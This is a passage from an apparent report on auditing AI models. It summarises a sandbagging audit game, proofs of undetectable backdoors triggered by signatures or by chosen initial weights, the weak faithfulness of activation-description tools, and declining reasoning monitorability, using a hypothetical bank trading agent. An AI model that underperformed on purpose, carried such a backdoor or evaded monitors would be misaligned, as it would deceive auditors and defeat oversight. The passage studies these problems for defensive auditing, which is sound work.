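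Human auditors also struggled in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team trained five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they did worse on certain tests than they could have. A second team spent 160 person-hours trying to identify those two from transcripts, prompts and probes of the models' activations. It classified only one model correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagging the other three. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, while tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

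The probes correctly pointed to deception in one model but also raised false alarms on models that weren't sandbagging. Fine-tuning worked better, since training on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models. But fine-tuning sometimes improved the other models too, so it is better for measuring what a model can do than for proving that it was sandbagging. The study had only one team of auditors and ten models, including five from a practice game, so it can't establish how often any of these methods would succeed.

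### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest developer can defeat inspection in some cases. In one example, a bank pays another company to train a model that approves loans. The company builds in a backdoor, then sells customers advice on how to change a few digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan.

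One of their proofs applies to any model, but only when the auditor can't see inside it. The backdoor uses a digital signature, which anyone can check but nobody can feasibly forge without a secret key. The altered model behaves differently only when its input contains a valid signature. An auditor without the key has no practical way to find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ.

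Another proof applies even when auditors have all the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain simple models, such as a type of network with a single hidden layer. To plant a backdoor, the company replaces the random numbers that start the training with specially chosen ones, but otherwise uses the agreed training method and data. To tell these numbers from ordinary random ones, an auditor would have to solve a mathematical problem that experts believe no efficient program can solve. If they are right, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one. Like the theorem on prompt filters, the proof shows that such models can exist, but it doesn't extend to today's language models.

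A record of the data wouldn't expose this company, because it used the right data. A verified record of the whole training run could expose it, if the record covered the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the auditor supply those numbers, or that several parties generate them together. Choi and colleagues' scheme requires developers to compute the starting weights from a hash of the data, for a similar purpose. Verification helps much less if the bank also depends on the company to choose the training method.

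A barrier can also help against a backdoor, which does nothing until its trigger appears in the input. Loan applicants write part of the loan model's input, so they can easily include a trigger. Outsiders would find it harder to send one to a trading agent that receives only prices and approved research, though they might create a trigger pattern in the prices by trading.

Audits can't yet rule out serious deception by a developer. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out such deception only at the highest. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible and describe the lowest as the peak of current practice.

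### How far to trust what the tools report

Tools that describe a model's activations in words are easy to use but can be wrong. They learn to write descriptions from which another model can rebuild the activations, and *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that nothing in this training forces the descriptions to be faithful. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) says that existing tools can omit or invent information. Its alternative reconstructs the text behind an activation and then has a separate model answer questions about that text, so a person can inspect the reconstruction. Dubach adds that Anthropic's tool partly learned its style from passages in which another Claude model imagined what a model's thoughts would sound like. A description that reads like an inner monologue is therefore weak evidence that the audited model has one.

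Another objection is that a tool may rewrite the text the model is processing, without using the activation. This would be a serious problem if the deal memo were in the trading agent's context. The tool might mention a takeover because it had reconstructed part of the memo, and an auditor could mistake this for proof that the agent had used the memo.

Each tool is also trained to read one model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that auditors will more often receive a fine-tuned copy, and that training a new tool for every copy would cost more than the audit. If the bank had fine-tuned its agent, an auditor would probably have to take a tool made for the original model and check that it still worked on the fine-tuned one before using it.

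A model's written reasoning takes much less work to examine, but it is becoming less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which reports on AISI's tests of models before release, found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood. An input log written by separate software doesn't have this weakness, because its accuracy doesn't depend on what the model discloses.

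### Combining the methods on the trading agent

The regulator could begin by listing possible explanations for the purchase. The agent may have learned of the bid from the merger desk's files, from its training or from a clue such as a cut in its trading limit. Public information may have given it good reason to buy, or it may have been lucky. Someone may also have planted a behaviour in it that led to the purchase.

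If the training dates, the input log and the record of trading limits show no way that news of the bid could have reached the model, the remaining explanations are public research, luck and a planted behaviour. The regulator can't easily distinguish these using input records, so inspecting the model and testing its behaviour are most useful here.

Shortening the list also makes inspection more reliable. Suppose a probe detects 90% of the requests where the agent relies on a takeover, but also flags 2% of all other requests. At 20,000 requests a day, it would produce about 4,000 false alarms in ten trading days. If the log shows that only 150 requests mentioned the rival or contained material labelled as the merger desk's, the auditor could examine just those and expect about three false alarms. The log search should also include code names such as "Project Heron", or it could miss the most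 important requests.

Inspection can also reveal a gap in the barrier. Suppose a tool reports that the agent was considering a takeover of the rival, though nothing in that day's log obviously pointed to one. The report may be false, or the agent may have inferred a takeover from public news. To check, the auditor can rerun the decision several times with only the public inputs. If the tool no longer reports a takeover, something else in the original context probably gave it away, and the bank should look for a proxy or a side channel.

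O'Neil's method suits detecting misuse of public data, which no barrier can stop. If the agent placed orders that it meant to cancel, an auditor would see the pattern in the bank's full record of orders and cancellations, without access to the model's internals. The auditor would need new tests, and perhaps probes designed for that behaviour, to learn whether the agent would do this in a market it hasn't yet encountered.

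If the bank rents the model, it can't read the activations itself. The supplier would have to run the probe on the agent's logged contexts, which contain the bank's trading plans and, if the barrier failed, the client's bid. The bank and the supplier would therefore have to agree in advance where the supplier may run the probe and who may see the results.
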